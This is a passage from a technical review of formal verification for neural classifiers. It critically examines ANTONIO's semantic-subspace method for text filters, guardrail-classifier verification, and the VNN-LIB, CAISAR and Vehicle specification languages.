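The encoder turns the original and its six variants into seven vectors. The smallest and largest of the seven values in each of the 30 coordinates bound a hyper-rectangle. Casadio and colleagues call this a semantic subspace, in contrast to an ε-cube, which they draw around a sentence's vector without using any variants. They build a semantic subspace for every positive training sentence. Their tables list 3,400 rectangles for the robot data, but the volumes and sentence counts in the same tables imply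 2,890.

Seven points span at most six dimensions, but the rectangle usually extends in all thirty. So almost no vector in the rectangle is a sentence or even a mixture of the seven sentences.

A two-dimensional example shows how ANTONIO makes such boxes fit better. Suppose four wanted sentences have the vectors (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.8), and an unwanted one has (0.8, 0.3). The smallest box around the wanted sentences measures 0.8 by 0.7, so its area is 0.56. It also contains the unwanted sentence.

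Rotating the axes by 45 degrees excludes it, as it excluded "bad" in the word-vector example, and reduces the area of the box to 0.15. Casadio and colleagues find the best rotation with singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, and they use it for all their regions.

Shrinking instead moves one side of the original box just past the unwanted point. Moving the right side from 0.9 to just under 0.8 excludes one wanted sentence. Raising the bottom from 0.1 to just above 0.3 excludes two, so the algorithm moves the right side. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that the new side is so close to the unwanted sentence that variants of that sentence can remain inside the box, and a classifier that labels them correctly will then fail verification. Their margin is e⁻¹⁰⁰. Subtracting this from 0.8 in double-precision arithmetic still gives 0.8,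 so the unwanted sentence itself may stay on the edge of the box.

Clustering splits the wanted sentences into groups and draws a box around each group. If the two lower points form one group and the two upper points form another, neither box contains the unwanted sentence.

### Small regions are easy to prove and nearly empty

Casadio and colleagues judge a set of regions by two percentages. Verifiability is the share of regions in which a verifier can prove that every vector gets the positive label. Generalisability applies the containment test from the pump room to a sample of new sentences, and is the share whose vectors fall inside at least one region.

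The new sentences are further random variations of the positive training sentences, 144,500 for the robot data and 11,209 for the medical data. The table compares cubes around each sentence, rectangles around each sentence's variants, and one large rectangle around all positive sentences, shrunk to exclude the negative ones. ERAN is a verifier based on abstract interpretation. The last column gives results for classifiers trained on the same kind of region, described below.

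| Data | Regions | New sentences inside | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | Marabou, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | cubes, ε = 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67% | – | – |
| Robot | cubes, ε = 0.05 | 38.47% | 0% | 1.79% | 18.46% |
| Robot | word-level rectangles | 47.67% | 1.80% | 11.69% | 45.12% |
| Robot | one large rectangle | 50.91% | 0% | – | – |
| Medical | cubes, ε = 0.005 | 0.09% | 97.86% | – | – |
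| Medical | cubes, ε = 0.05 | 28.49% | 5.00% | 37.96% | 62.57% |
| Medical | Polyjuice rectangles | 28.74% | 50.09% | 61.57% | 82.24% |
| Medical | one large rectangle | 37.13% | 0% | – | – |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but contain few of the new sentences. They contain 2,821 in the robot data, fewer than one per cube, and ten in the medical data. A proof over such a cube therefore adds little to running the classifier on the sentence at its centre. Making the sides ten times longer multiplies the volume by 10³⁰, because there are 30 coordinates. The larger cubes contain over a third of the new robot sentences, but ERAN cannot verify any of these cubes.

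The word-level rectangles have almost the same average volume as the larger cubes (1.28 × 10⁻³⁰ compared with 10⁻³⁰), but they contain more new sentences, and Marabou verifies more than six times as many rectangles as cubes. Since the volumes are so close, the improvement must come from the rectangles' shape and position.

The medical data support this less clearly. For these data, Casadio and colleagues built the rectangles with Polyjuice, a language model that rewrites whole sentences. The Polyjuice rectangles have about 200 times the average volume of the larger cubes but contain only 28 more of the new sentences. However, many more of the rectangles than the cubes can be proved. Polyjuice is also an odd choice because its designers made it to generate counterfactuals, which are often meant to differ in meaning from the original.

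Large regions do badly on both measures. The single robot rectangle has about 2 × 10¹⁶ times the volume of all the word-level rectangles together, yet the share of new sentences it contains is only three percentage points higher, and ERAN cannot verify it. Splitting the positive sentences into 50 to 250 clusters hardly helps, since ERAN verified at most 1.33% of the cluster boxes for the robot data and 4.08% for the medical data.

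### Training on the regions

To make more regions provable, Casadio and colleagues trained the classifier on difficult points inside them. For each training sentence, a search starts at the sentence's vector and takes several steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Steps are longer in coordinates where the rectangle is wider, and any step that leaves the rectangle is moved back to its edge. The classifier is then trained to give the resulting point the positive label.

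This raised the share of word-level rectangles that Marabou could prove from 11.69% to 45.12%, while accuracy on the robot test sentences fell by only about one percentage point. Adding the variants to the training data without any search didn't help, as Marabou then proved 11.30%. That makes sense because almost all of each rectangle lies between and around the sentences, where the variants give the classifier no examples.

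Casadio and colleagues conclude that the training succeeds because it uses knowledge of the variants. Their robot data support this less well than their medical data. On the robot data, a classifier trained on plain cubes with ε = 0.05 reached 41.93% on the same word-level rectangles, so most of the gain came from searching regions of roughly the right size. On the medical data, training on Polyjuice rectangles made 82.24% of those rectangles provable, compared with 66.22% after training on cubes.

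The choice of verifier matters at least as much. Casadio and colleagues gave the medical classifier trained on Polyjuice rectangles to four tools:

| Verifier | Shape of the regions | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | rotated rectangles | 88.41% |
| Marabou | rotated rectangles | 82.24% |
| ERAN | rotated rectangles | 57.36% |
| CORA | zonotopes | 55.73% |
| CORA | rotated rectangles | 29.10% |

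With CORA, changing from rectangles to the tighter zonotopes nearly doubled the share. The two strongest tools do not accept zonotopes in practice, so it is unknown how much the tighter shape would improve their results. With identical rectangles, the share ranges from 29% to 88% depending on the tool, so low verifiability may be due to the verifier rather than the classifier.

### How new the new sentences are

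The word-level rectangles contain 47.67% of the new robot sentences, which Casadio and colleagues call an encouraging result. How encouraging it is depends on how new the sentences are. They produced them by applying eleven kinds of change, four times each, to the training sentences around which they had already drawn the rectangles, and six of the eleven are the word-level changes they used to build those rectangles.

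If all eleven kinds are equally common, the six kinds make up about 55% of the test sentences, so they could account for all of the 47.67%. Some of these test sentences are probably identical to the ones used to build the regions, because "Are you a robot?" has only one verb, and negating it or changing its tense gives the same result every time. The other five kinds are typos, such as "Are you a rboot?" None of the changes turns "Are you a robot?" into "Am I speaking with a person?"

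A rough calculation suggests that genuinely new wordings would do worse. Suppose a rectangle encloses seven vectors and an eighth comes from the same source. In any one coordinate, the chance that the eighth value lies between the smallest and largest of the other seven is 6/8. If the 30 coordinates were independent, the chance of falling inside in all of them would be 0.75³⁰, or about 1 in 5,600. Real coordinates are not independent, and a sentence can also land in another sentence's rectangle, so the true share would be higher. It would probably still be small, because a sentence falls outside a rectangle if even one of its coordinates is out of range, and only seven sentences set each range.

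The 47.67% also includes sentences in rectangles that no verifier has proved. After training, Marabou proved 45.12% of the rectangles. If these rectangles hold a proportionate share of the test sentences, the proofs cover only about 22% of those sentences.

In a later set of experiments, Casadio and colleagues counted only sentences in proved rectangles. They also used more varied sentences, with up to sixteen variants of each original: five with typos, six with word-level changes and five paraphrased by Vicuna. The table gives Marabou's results with the 22-million-parameter encoder. "Filtered" means they first removed variants whose vectors were too far from the original's.

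| Data | Training | Rectangles proved | Variants inside proved rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | ordinary | 2.56% | 2.85% |
| Robot | on the rectangles | 15.92% | 19.00% |
| Robot | on filtered rectangles | 21.89% | 21.65% |
| Medical | ordinary | 58.71% | 58.82% |
| Medical | on the rectangles | 70.61% | 70.05% |
| Medical | on filtered rectangles | 73.47% | 70.60% |

The two percentages in each row are almost equal. Casadio and colleagues use the same formula for the variants that build the rectangles and for the variants they count. If these are the same sentences, each one lies in its own rectangle by construction before filtering. That would explain why the last column mostly repeats the one before it, and it would mean that these figures provide no evidence about unseen sentences.

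Counting how many questions from the datasets' test sets, which nobody used to draw regions, fall inside proved rectangles would settle the matter. The published tables do not include this figure. Casadio and colleagues argue that even 21.65% is enough for a robust filter for the robot question, because the dataset contains many deliberately varied wordings of it. For medicine, they suggest collecting only the most dangerous questions and building the proved regions around those.

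Larger encoders did not help. With encoders of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, the rectangles were more than 10⁵⁰ times larger, and even after training, Marabou could verify only 11% to 12% of them for the robot data.

### Paraphrases that drop the question

So far, we have assumed that the variants have the same correct label as the original, but Vicuna's paraphrases often break this assumption. Its question about enjoying conversation, mentioned at the start, left out the part of the original that asked about the chatbot. It also turned the medical query "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!" and paraphrased a query about a missed period as sentences about having misplaced it. It added low blood sugar as a cause to a question about headaches from not eating enough.

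Casadio and colleagues asked two people to compare 290 variants with their originals. One person considered the label wrong for 20% of the 50 Vicuna paraphrases from the robot data, and the other for 24%. For typos and word-level changes, the figures were 1% and 5%. For the medical paraphrases, they were 4% and 0%, although the second person was unsure about 26%.

The two raters often disagreed about which variants had the wrong label, with an agreement score of 0.29, where 1 would be perfect. Part of the difficulty is the task itself. One original question, about a computer with emotions, contains "does that make you a computer or an actual human?", and its variant ends "does that make it a machine or a person". The variant replaces "you" with "it", so the question is no longer about the chatbot. Both raters judged the two similar in meaning but considered the label wrong for the variant.

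The filter in the table above is meant to remove bad variants. It computes the cosine of the angle between the variant's vector and the original's, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, and drops variants that score 0.6 or less. It removed a third of Vicuna's paraphrases of robot questions with the smallest encoder, but only 18% with the largest. Casadio and colleagues note that these scores look much more favourable than the human ratings. The filter relies on the encoder's own vectors, so it cannot catch a sentence that the encoder wrongly places close to the original.

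The encoder can miss even a negation. The filter removed only 131 of 17,340 word-level variants of robot questions. If each of the six changes appears equally often, 2,890 of the variants are negations, so at least 95% of those passed. That may be acceptable for this dataset, since "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" still calls for an honest answer. Casadio and colleagues did not use negation on the medical data, where it would have turned "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee".

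*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) treats negation as a change of meaning and proposes a check of the encoder that does not depend on one fixed threshold. For each text, the user supplies a list of edits that should preserve the meaning, such as synonyms and harmless typos, and another list of edits that should change it, such as negation or swapping who did what to whom. The check compares two squared distances:

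gap = (smallest distance moved by a meaning-changing edit)² − (largest distance moved by a meaning-preserving edit)².

If the gap is positive, some ball around the text contains every harmless edit on the lists and none of the harmful ones. Otherwise, no ball around the text can separate the two lists, and the encoder has failed for this text. For example, suppose a typo moves a sentence by 0.3 and adding "not" moves it by 0.2. The gap is 0.2² − 0.3² = −0.05, so any ball that includes the typo also includes the negation. The check is exact for the edits on the lists but doesn't cover any others.

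### Counting the wrong sentences in a region

Casadio and colleagues measure the remaining mistakes with a third percentage, the embedding error, which is the share of regions that contain at least one sentence from the wrong class. To compute it for the robot data, they checked whether any of 40,270 variants of negative sentences fell into the proved rectangles for positive ones.

In the worst case, three of 3,400 rectangles contained a negative sentence, an error of 0.09%, and for the medical data none did. One of these sentences was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?", which the encoder had placed close to questions about robots. Some errors may come from the labels instead of the encoder. The dataset labels "are robot you you a" as negative because it is ungrammatical, but ANTONIO labels scrambled versions of positive sentences as positive, and these can be nearly identical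 to it.

The figure of 0.09% is too low. It is a percentage of all rectangles, but the error count seems to include only errors in proved rectangles, since it changes with the classifier even where the rectangles stay the same. In the worst case, Marabou had proved 21.89% of the rectangles, or roughly 630. Three errors among these give about 0.5%, which is still small.

The more serious reason is that the test includes only variants of negative sentences. Vicuna's question about enjoying conversation is a variant of a positive sentence. If ANTONIO used it to build a rectangle, that rectangle contains it by construction, but the embedding error does not count it. The robot data have about four Vicuna paraphrases per rectangle. If a fifth of all paraphrases have the wrong label, as the more lenient of the two people judged, then at least about a fifth of the rectangles contain one, even if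 the bad paraphrases all fall in the same rectangles. If they are spread at random, the share is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%.

This estimate is rough because it rests on 50 sentences, the filter removes some bad paraphrases, and the rectangles Marabou can verify may contain fewer bad paraphrases than the others. But even the lower figure is hundreds of times the reported 0.09%.

These mistakes also affect the classifier, because it learns to give the positive label throughout each rectangle. With the smallest encoder, training on the rectangles raised the share of robot questions in the test set that the classifier caught from 91.3% to 98.6%, but the share of flagged messages that were robot questions fell from 95.7% to 85.0%. With the largest encoder, the latter share fell to 60.2%.

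Casadio and colleagues accept that embedding errors cannot be eliminated, because no program can decide in general whether two sentences mean the same thing. They recommend reporting the embedding error alongside the other two measures. They also point out that a filter can tolerate such errors when verification covers only its critical class. For example, no harm is done if a user asks whether the chatbot enjoys conversation and is told that it is a machine. If the regions instead stood for messages that are safe to answer, the same kind of error would let a dangerous message through with a proof that it is safe.

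They suggest using the proved regions together with the classifier in the finished filter. This would not change any decision, because the classifier already gives the positive label to every vector in a proved region. The proof guarantees, before anyone has typed a message, that the filter will catch every message that lands in those regions. How useful that guarantee is depends on how many real messages land there.

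### A box around everything harmful

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) apply ANTONIO's rotated rectangles to guardrail classifiers, which decide whether a message to a language model is harmful. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to recognise toxic text. In each, a large transformer turns the message into a vector and a final layer turns the vector into a score. They draw the region around these vectors, so the proof again does not cover the transformer.

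The final layer computes a weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b and passes it through a sigmoid, which increases with its input. The lowest score in a rectangle is therefore at the corner that has the lower bound of each coordinate with a positive weight and the upper bound of each coordinate with a negative weight. The classifier flags everything in the rectangle exactly when the score at this corner is above the threshold, so no verifier is needed.

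Kezins and colleagues drew their rectangles around 10,000 toxic messages, either all together or in clusters, and every configuration failed for all three classifiers. They call these failures safety holes, but the results for ANTONIO's large rectangle and its clusters suggest a different explanation, because boxes around many different sentences hardly ever pass.

High dimensions make failure especially likely. Suppose a vector has 768 coordinates, as in the standard version of BERT, and each can raise or lower the weighted sum by up to 0.1. At the worst corner of the region, every coordinate lowers the sum by 0.1, for a total of 76.8. If the coordinates varied independently and uniformly within their ranges, the sum would typically change by only about 1.6. A real message is very unlikely to come near the worst corner.

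Kezins and colleagues tested their regions on 100 toxic and 100 harmless messages that were separate from those used to build the regions, rather than on variants of the same messages. With GPT-2, the single rectangle contained 83 of the toxic messages, but its precision was only 56%, which means it also contained either 44 or about 65 of the harmless ones, depending on how one reads their definition of precision. A classifier that labels these harmless messages correctly must fail verification. With Llama, the rectangle contained only 23 of the toxic messages, so even a successful proof would have missed most of what it was meant to cover.

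They also tried replacing the rectangles with a mixture of bell-shaped distributions fitted to the toxic vectors. Because the weighted sum is linear, each of these produces a bell-shaped distribution of sums. They could then calculate the chance that a toxic message scores above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, they report coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures don't depend on the rectangles' extreme corners, but they apply to real messages only to the extent that the fitted distributions match the vectors of real messages.

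When verification fails on a rectangle, it yields a counterexample, which in the car's case led directly to the fault. Here the counterexample is a vector that compresses an entire message, and Kezins and colleagues write that it cannot be turned back into text. Nobody can tell from the vector whether the classifier has missed a toxic message or correctly passed a harmless one, or whether any message could produce that vector.

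## One image property in VNN-LIB, CAISAR and Vehicle

The vector for a handwritten digit is a list of brightness values that anyone can display as an image, whereas a person can't interpret a sentence's vector by reading its numbers. So if a specification for a digit classifier is hard to interpret, the cause is the notation, not the encoding.

Take local robustness on MNIST with ε = 0.01. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixel values, and the classifier returns ten scores. The property is:

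for every image x₀ with label l in the dataset, and every x with 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 and |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ 0.01 at every pixel i, label l gets the highest score.

The comparison here covers how much of this sentence remains in each notation, not whether such a box captures "looks the same".

### One line of mathematics, two thousand lines of VNN-LIB

VNN-LIB 1.0 has no vectors and no way to write "for every pixel", so each pixel is a separate variable with its own limits. Suppose an image shows a 7, its top left pixel is black and a pixel near the middle has a brightness of 0.5. The query then contains lines like these:

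```
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 0.01))
...
(assert (>= X_350 0.49))
(assert (<= X_350 0.51))
...
(assert (or (>= Y_0 Y_7) (>= Y_1 Y_7) ... (>= Y_9 Y_7)))
```

Two limits for each of 784 pixels make 1,568 lines. Such files usually also declare the 784 inputs and ten outputs on separate lines, which brings the total to 2,363. Cordeiro and colleagues put the length at a couple of thousand lines. Each file covers one image, so the 10,000 MNIST test images need 10,000 files, with about 24 million lines in total.

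The number 0.01 appears only where a pixel is black. In the first line, the lower limit is 0 instead of −0.01 because of the valid pixel range, but a reader has to guess this. The file contains no reference to the dataset or the network.

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a new version on 14 December 2025. (Ladner and colleagues count it as a 2026 release.) After a line with the version number, the same query begins with a declaration:

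```
(declare-network classifier
  (declare-input  image  real [28,28])
  (declare-output scores real [10]))

(assert (>= image[12,14] 0.49))
(assert (<= image[12,14] 0.51))
...
```

A reader can now see that the input is a 28 by 28 grid and that the limits apply to row 12, column 14. Roy and colleagues explain that the word `real` explicitly allows the verifier to calculate with exact numbers, even though the network rounds when it runs. Someone who wants a proof about the rounded calculation can write `float32` instead, if the verifier supports it.

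The new version does not make the query much shorter, because each comparison still concerns single elements and all 1,568 limits remain. The query still deliberately omits the network file, which the user names when starting the verifier. Roy and colleagues wanted queries to remain valid when someone re-exports a network and its internal names change.

The 2026 competition was the first test of the new format. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the main track came with a version 2.0 file, and tools used version 1.0 instead when a construct was unsupported. The organisers aim to move fully to version 2.0 next year.

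### The same property in CAISAR and Vehicle

CAISAR's specification language extends WhyML, the language of Why3, an established platform for verifying ordinary programs. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, and Cordeiro and colleagues both print robustness examples, from which one can assemble this extract:

```
constant feature_bounds: Feature.bounds =
  Feature.{ lower = (0.0:t); upper = (1.0:t) }

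goal robustness:
  let nn = read_model model_filename in
  let dataset = read_dataset dataset_filename in
  let eps = (0.01:t) in
  CSV.forall_ dataset (fun l e ->
    forall perturbed_e.
      has_length perturbed_e (length e) ->
      FeatureVector.valid feature_bounds perturbed_e ->
      let perturbation = perturbed_e - e in
      bounded_by_epsilon perturbation eps ->
      advises label_bounds nn perturbed_e l)
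```

Here `l` and `e` are the label and pixel values of one image, and `advises` means that label `l` gets the highest score. The valid range, ε and the loop over the dataset each appear once. CAISAR reads the images from a table with one image per row and generates the long queries itself.

In Vehicle, the central part looks like this, with the definitions of `validImage`, `bounded` and `advises` left out:

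```
type Image = Tensor Real [28, 28]
type Label = Index 10

@network
classifier : Image -> Tensor Real [10]

@dataset
images : Tensor Image [n]

@dataset
labels : Tensor Label [n]

robustAround : Image -> Label -> Bool
robustAround image label = forall d .
  bounded d and validImage (image + d) => advises (image + d) label

@property
robustness : Tensor Bool [n]
robustness = foreach i . robustAround (images ! i) (labels ! i)
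```

The user supplies the network and dataset files on the command line, as Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* shows. Early versions were slow to generate queries for so many pixels. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of vehicle-lang*, version 0.2.0 cut the time for this property from about 50 years per image to 1.5 seconds.

A further notation, DNNP, belongs to the Python framework DNNV, and Cordeiro and colleagues criticise it for lacking strong typing. The other four notations record the following:

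| | VNN-LIB 1.0 | VNN-LIB 2.0 | CAISAR | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | fixed: X and Y | chosen by the user | chosen by the user | chosen by the user |
| Shape of the image | no | 28 by 28 | length only | 28 by 28 |
| Valid pixel range | merged into each limit | merged into each limit | stated once | stated once |
| Dataset | no | no | file read by the specification | declared, file supplied later |
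| Network file | supplied to the verifier | supplied to the verifier | file read by the specification | declared, file supplied later |
| Embedding function | no | only as another network | as a formula | as a formula |

The last row matters when the classifier expects scaled inputs. Suppose it was trained on (x − 0.13) / 0.31, which roughly centres MNIST's brightness values and rescales them. In Vehicle, the user adds this formula as a function `normalise` and writes `classifier (normalise x)`. The compiler then turns the limits 0.49 and 0.51 into 1.161 and 1.226. In VNN-LIB, someone has to do this arithmetic beforehand, as was done for ACAS Xu.

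### What the types catch and what they miss

Vehicle's type-checker compares tensor dimensions, so it rejects a specification that treats the image as 28 by 29 or refers to an eleventh score. It also distinguishes images from labels. In Cordeiro and colleagues' printed Vehicle example, one function call passes the image and label in the wrong order, and another uses an undefined name. A compiler would reject both mistakes, which the extract above corrects. Their CAISAR example passes a dataset where the predicate takes ε, which is also a type error.

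CAISAR's types do not include dimensions. Cordeiro and colleagues regard this as a weakness because dimensions in types could prevent common runtime errors. CAISAR instead requires a separate condition on the length, such as the `has_length` line above. A list of 784 values meets this condition whether it came from a 28 by 28 image or a 14 by 56 one.

VNN-LIB 2.0 lies in between. Its rules forbid indices outside the declared shape and comparisons between numbers of different types, such as `float16` and `float32`. They also require the network file to match the declaration. But they match inputs by order, not name. If a network takes same-sized images from a left and a right camera, someone can declare them in the wrong order without breaking any rule.

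No type system here would detect that the rows and columns of every digit had been swapped, because the result is still 28 by 28. The order of the axes can depend on how someone loads the network. The verifier NNV has an import setting for this order, described in its *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*. Swapped axes would at least be noticeable, because the classifier would misread many of the transposed digits and the proofs would fail.

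A mistake in the units can have the opposite effect. Suppose the dataset file stores brightness from 0 to 255, while the specification gives the valid range as 0 to 1. For a pixel stored as 200, the query requires a value between 199.99 and 200.01 that is also at most 1. No such value exists, so the region is empty and there can be no counterexample. All the types are correct, and unless a tool rejects the empty region, every image counts as proved robust, however bad the classifier is.

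One can expose this mistake by checking a second property that should fail, for example that the classifier labels every picture in the region around a 7 as a 3. If the verifier proves that too, the region is empty.

### Putting the preprocessing into the network file

CAISAR makes the mapping checkable by rewriting the network. In its ACAS Xu example, the WhyML function for Property 1 takes an encounter in physical units and ends with three steps. It normalises the five measurements (the embedding function), runs the network on them and picks out the output for "clear of conflict", then converts that output back into a score on the original scale (the unembedding function). CAISAR translates the arithmetic into ONNX operations and attaches them to the network. The verifier then receives limits in feet and radians, and a larger network that accepts inputs in those units. The same method would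 let a digit classifier accept unscaled pixels.

Mathematically, this changes nothing about the property, so a verifier should give the same answer either way. Alberti and colleagues tested this on the ten ACAS Xu properties, running each on one network:

| Verifier | Answers with normalised inputs | With the scaling inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 10 | 7 unchanged, 3 crashes |
| PyRAT | 6 | 2 unchanged, 8 timeouts |
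| Marabou, Python version | 8 | 1 unchanged, 3 reversed, 6 timeouts |
| Marabou | 7 | none |

Plain Marabou failed because it does not support Concat, the operation that joins separate numbers into a vector. The Python version's results are more worrying, because it reported counterexamples to three properties it had previously proved. Its one unchanged answer, a counterexample to Property 10, contradicts a proof by plain Marabou. Alberti and colleagues reported the inconsistency to Marabou's developers and suspect that rounding contributed to the error on Property 10, because CAISAR writes numbers with twice the precision the networks use.

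Scaling need not cause these crashes and timeouts. CAISAR splits the input vector, processes each number separately and joins the results, although verifiers work best on whole vectors, as Alberti and colleagues acknowledge. Folding the scaling into the first layer's weights, as with the car, would keep the network the same size.

Alberti and colleagues say that CAISAR works with existing verifiers without modifying them. But in the materials for an earlier version of their paper, *Artifact for CAV submission 169* (2025), they concede that they had to patch Marabou to accept inputs of different shapes, and nnenum to allow a network to use the same input more than once. Both patches changed how the tools read network files, not how they prove properties.

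Ladner and colleagues report that *Agate*, an early-stage entrant in the 2026 competition, goes further by merging the network and the entire query into a single network that encodes whether the query has a solution.

Roy and colleagues object to merging networks before verification, partly because the verified file is then not the one that runs. If the merged part is preprocessing, a team can avoid this by deploying the merged file and deleting the separate scaling code. CAISAR has had an option to save its generated networks since 2024. If the team keeps the separate code, the proof still depends on the two copies of the scaling formula agreeing.

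Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB allows the files to stay separate. A query can declare a preprocessing network and a classifier, then require each of the classifier's 784 inputs to equal the corresponding output of the preprocessing network. This includes the embedding function in the query without changing the classifier, but it adds 784 lines and requires a verifier that can handle two connected networks.

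### Resizing, tokenisers and the meaning of an operator

Resizing can be part of the network if the original picture always has the same size. A layer can shrink a 56 by 56 picture to 28 by 28 by averaging each 2 by 2 block of pixels. But an image library often resizes pictures of many sizes before the network runs, then rounds the results to whole brightness levels. ReLU layers cannot reproduce this rounding exactly because it makes sudden jumps. A VNN-LIB query also covers only one input size, because each declared shape consists of fixed numbers.

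Differences in this outside code can affect results. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study by Cidon and colleagues that found a 6% difference in accuracy across the whole image recognition pipeline, including camera noise and image processing.

A tokeniser is harder to include because its input is text, and VNN-LIB's element types are all numeric. The tokeniser splits the text according to rules and returns a list of whole numbers whose length depends on the sentence. A range of token numbers would be meaningless, since tokens 500 and 501 may have nothing in common. Studies of text therefore define their regions over the word or sentence vectors computed after tokenisation.

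Even when the ONNX file includes every step, users still need to know what each operation does. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX documentation describes convolution in one sentence and leaves details of other operations to external libraries. In resizing, small differences in how software positions pixels change the resulting image.

A working group formed in 2024 is developing SONNX, a safety-related profile of ONNX with precise definitions for a subset of operations. Jenn's talk *SONNX*, given at a 2026 conference, presents the group's aims and initial results. SONNX's *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a companion to a paper submitted in 2026, provides formally verified versions of some operations. Roy and colleagues note that the group has not announced a release date for the profile.

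### Which notation can state which mapping

The table extends the comparison to the other mappings. When a notation records shapes, its type-checker can check that they fit, so the last column lists only the remaining checks.

| Mapping | VNN-LIB 2.0 | CAISAR | Vehicle | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | results only, or another network | formula, moved into the network | formula, removed by the compiler | the compiler applies it; a test compares it with the deployed code |
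| Discrete values | "or" between the cases | "or" between the cases | "or" between the cases | the verifier checks each case; a person checks what the codes mean |
| Image transformation | another network | brightness as a formula, rotation as another network | brightness as a formula, rotation as another network | the verifier checks the range; a test compares the result with real pictures |
| Generator network | another network | another network | another network | the verifier checks the pictures it can draw; tests and people judge how realistic they are |
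| Text encoder | another network, without the tokeniser | another network, without the tokeniser | another network, without the tokeniser | tests on new sentences; people judge their meaning |

Verifiers cannot always prove a property that a specification language can state. Alberti and colleagues used CAISAR to chain two networks, as one would with a generator and a classifier. Within an hour, two of three verifiers had timed out, and the third could not prove the property. When the researchers compared the outputs of two networks on the same input, every verifier timed out.

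Unlike the older format, VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a query name a vector inside a network and restrict it, which could help with text encoders. If one file contains both the sentence encoder and the classifier, the query can limit the sentence vector while the verifier searches over the encoder's inputs. This excludes every sentence vector that the encoder cannot produce, removing some of the meaningless points in ANTONIO's rectangles. The search would still include points between real word vectors, and the verifier would have to process the encoder, which ANTONIO's developers considered too large.

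### Two attempts at the embedding gap

Cordeiro and colleagues write that Vehicle is the only existing attempt to provide programming language support for the embedding gap, and only Vehicle has a tick for it in their table of tools. This claim was already too strong when they published it in January 2025. According to the changelog in OCaml's *package caisar* (2025), CAISAR 2.0, released in June 2024, included an ACAS Xu example with explicit functions for normalising inputs and converting outputs back. CAISAR 2.0 could also move parts of a specification into the network. Julien Girard-Satabin, who works on CAISAR, co-wrote both Cordeiro and colleagues' paper and *The CAISAR Platform*, which says that CAISAR bridges the gap.

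Both tools let engineers state a property in physical units, then derive the query automatically. Vehicle does this by rewriting the conditions without changing the network, while CAISAR rewrites the network and keeps the conditions simple. CAISAR supports nine verifiers, including the competition's winner, far more than Vehicle does. An engineer can run several of them on the same specification, which is how the contradictory answers from Marabou were found.

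Vehicle's stronger claim is that it links the network's specification to a proof about the whole system. Its export to Agda made the car's safety theorem possible, and Alberti and colleagues' examples contain no comparable proof. But CAISAR inherits from Why3 a way to attach preconditions and guarantees to ordinary functions, and the ACAS Xu example uses it. A larger WhyML program could in principle call such a function and rely on its guarantee, so adding this link to CAISAR may take less work than Cordeiro and colleagues' table suggests.

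Both projects have continued to develop. CAISAR 5.0, released on 19 December 2025, can express robustness over an entire input domain instead of only around dataset images. Ecosyste.ms lists Vehicle releases up to 0.19.0, and the developers updated its online manual in June 2026.
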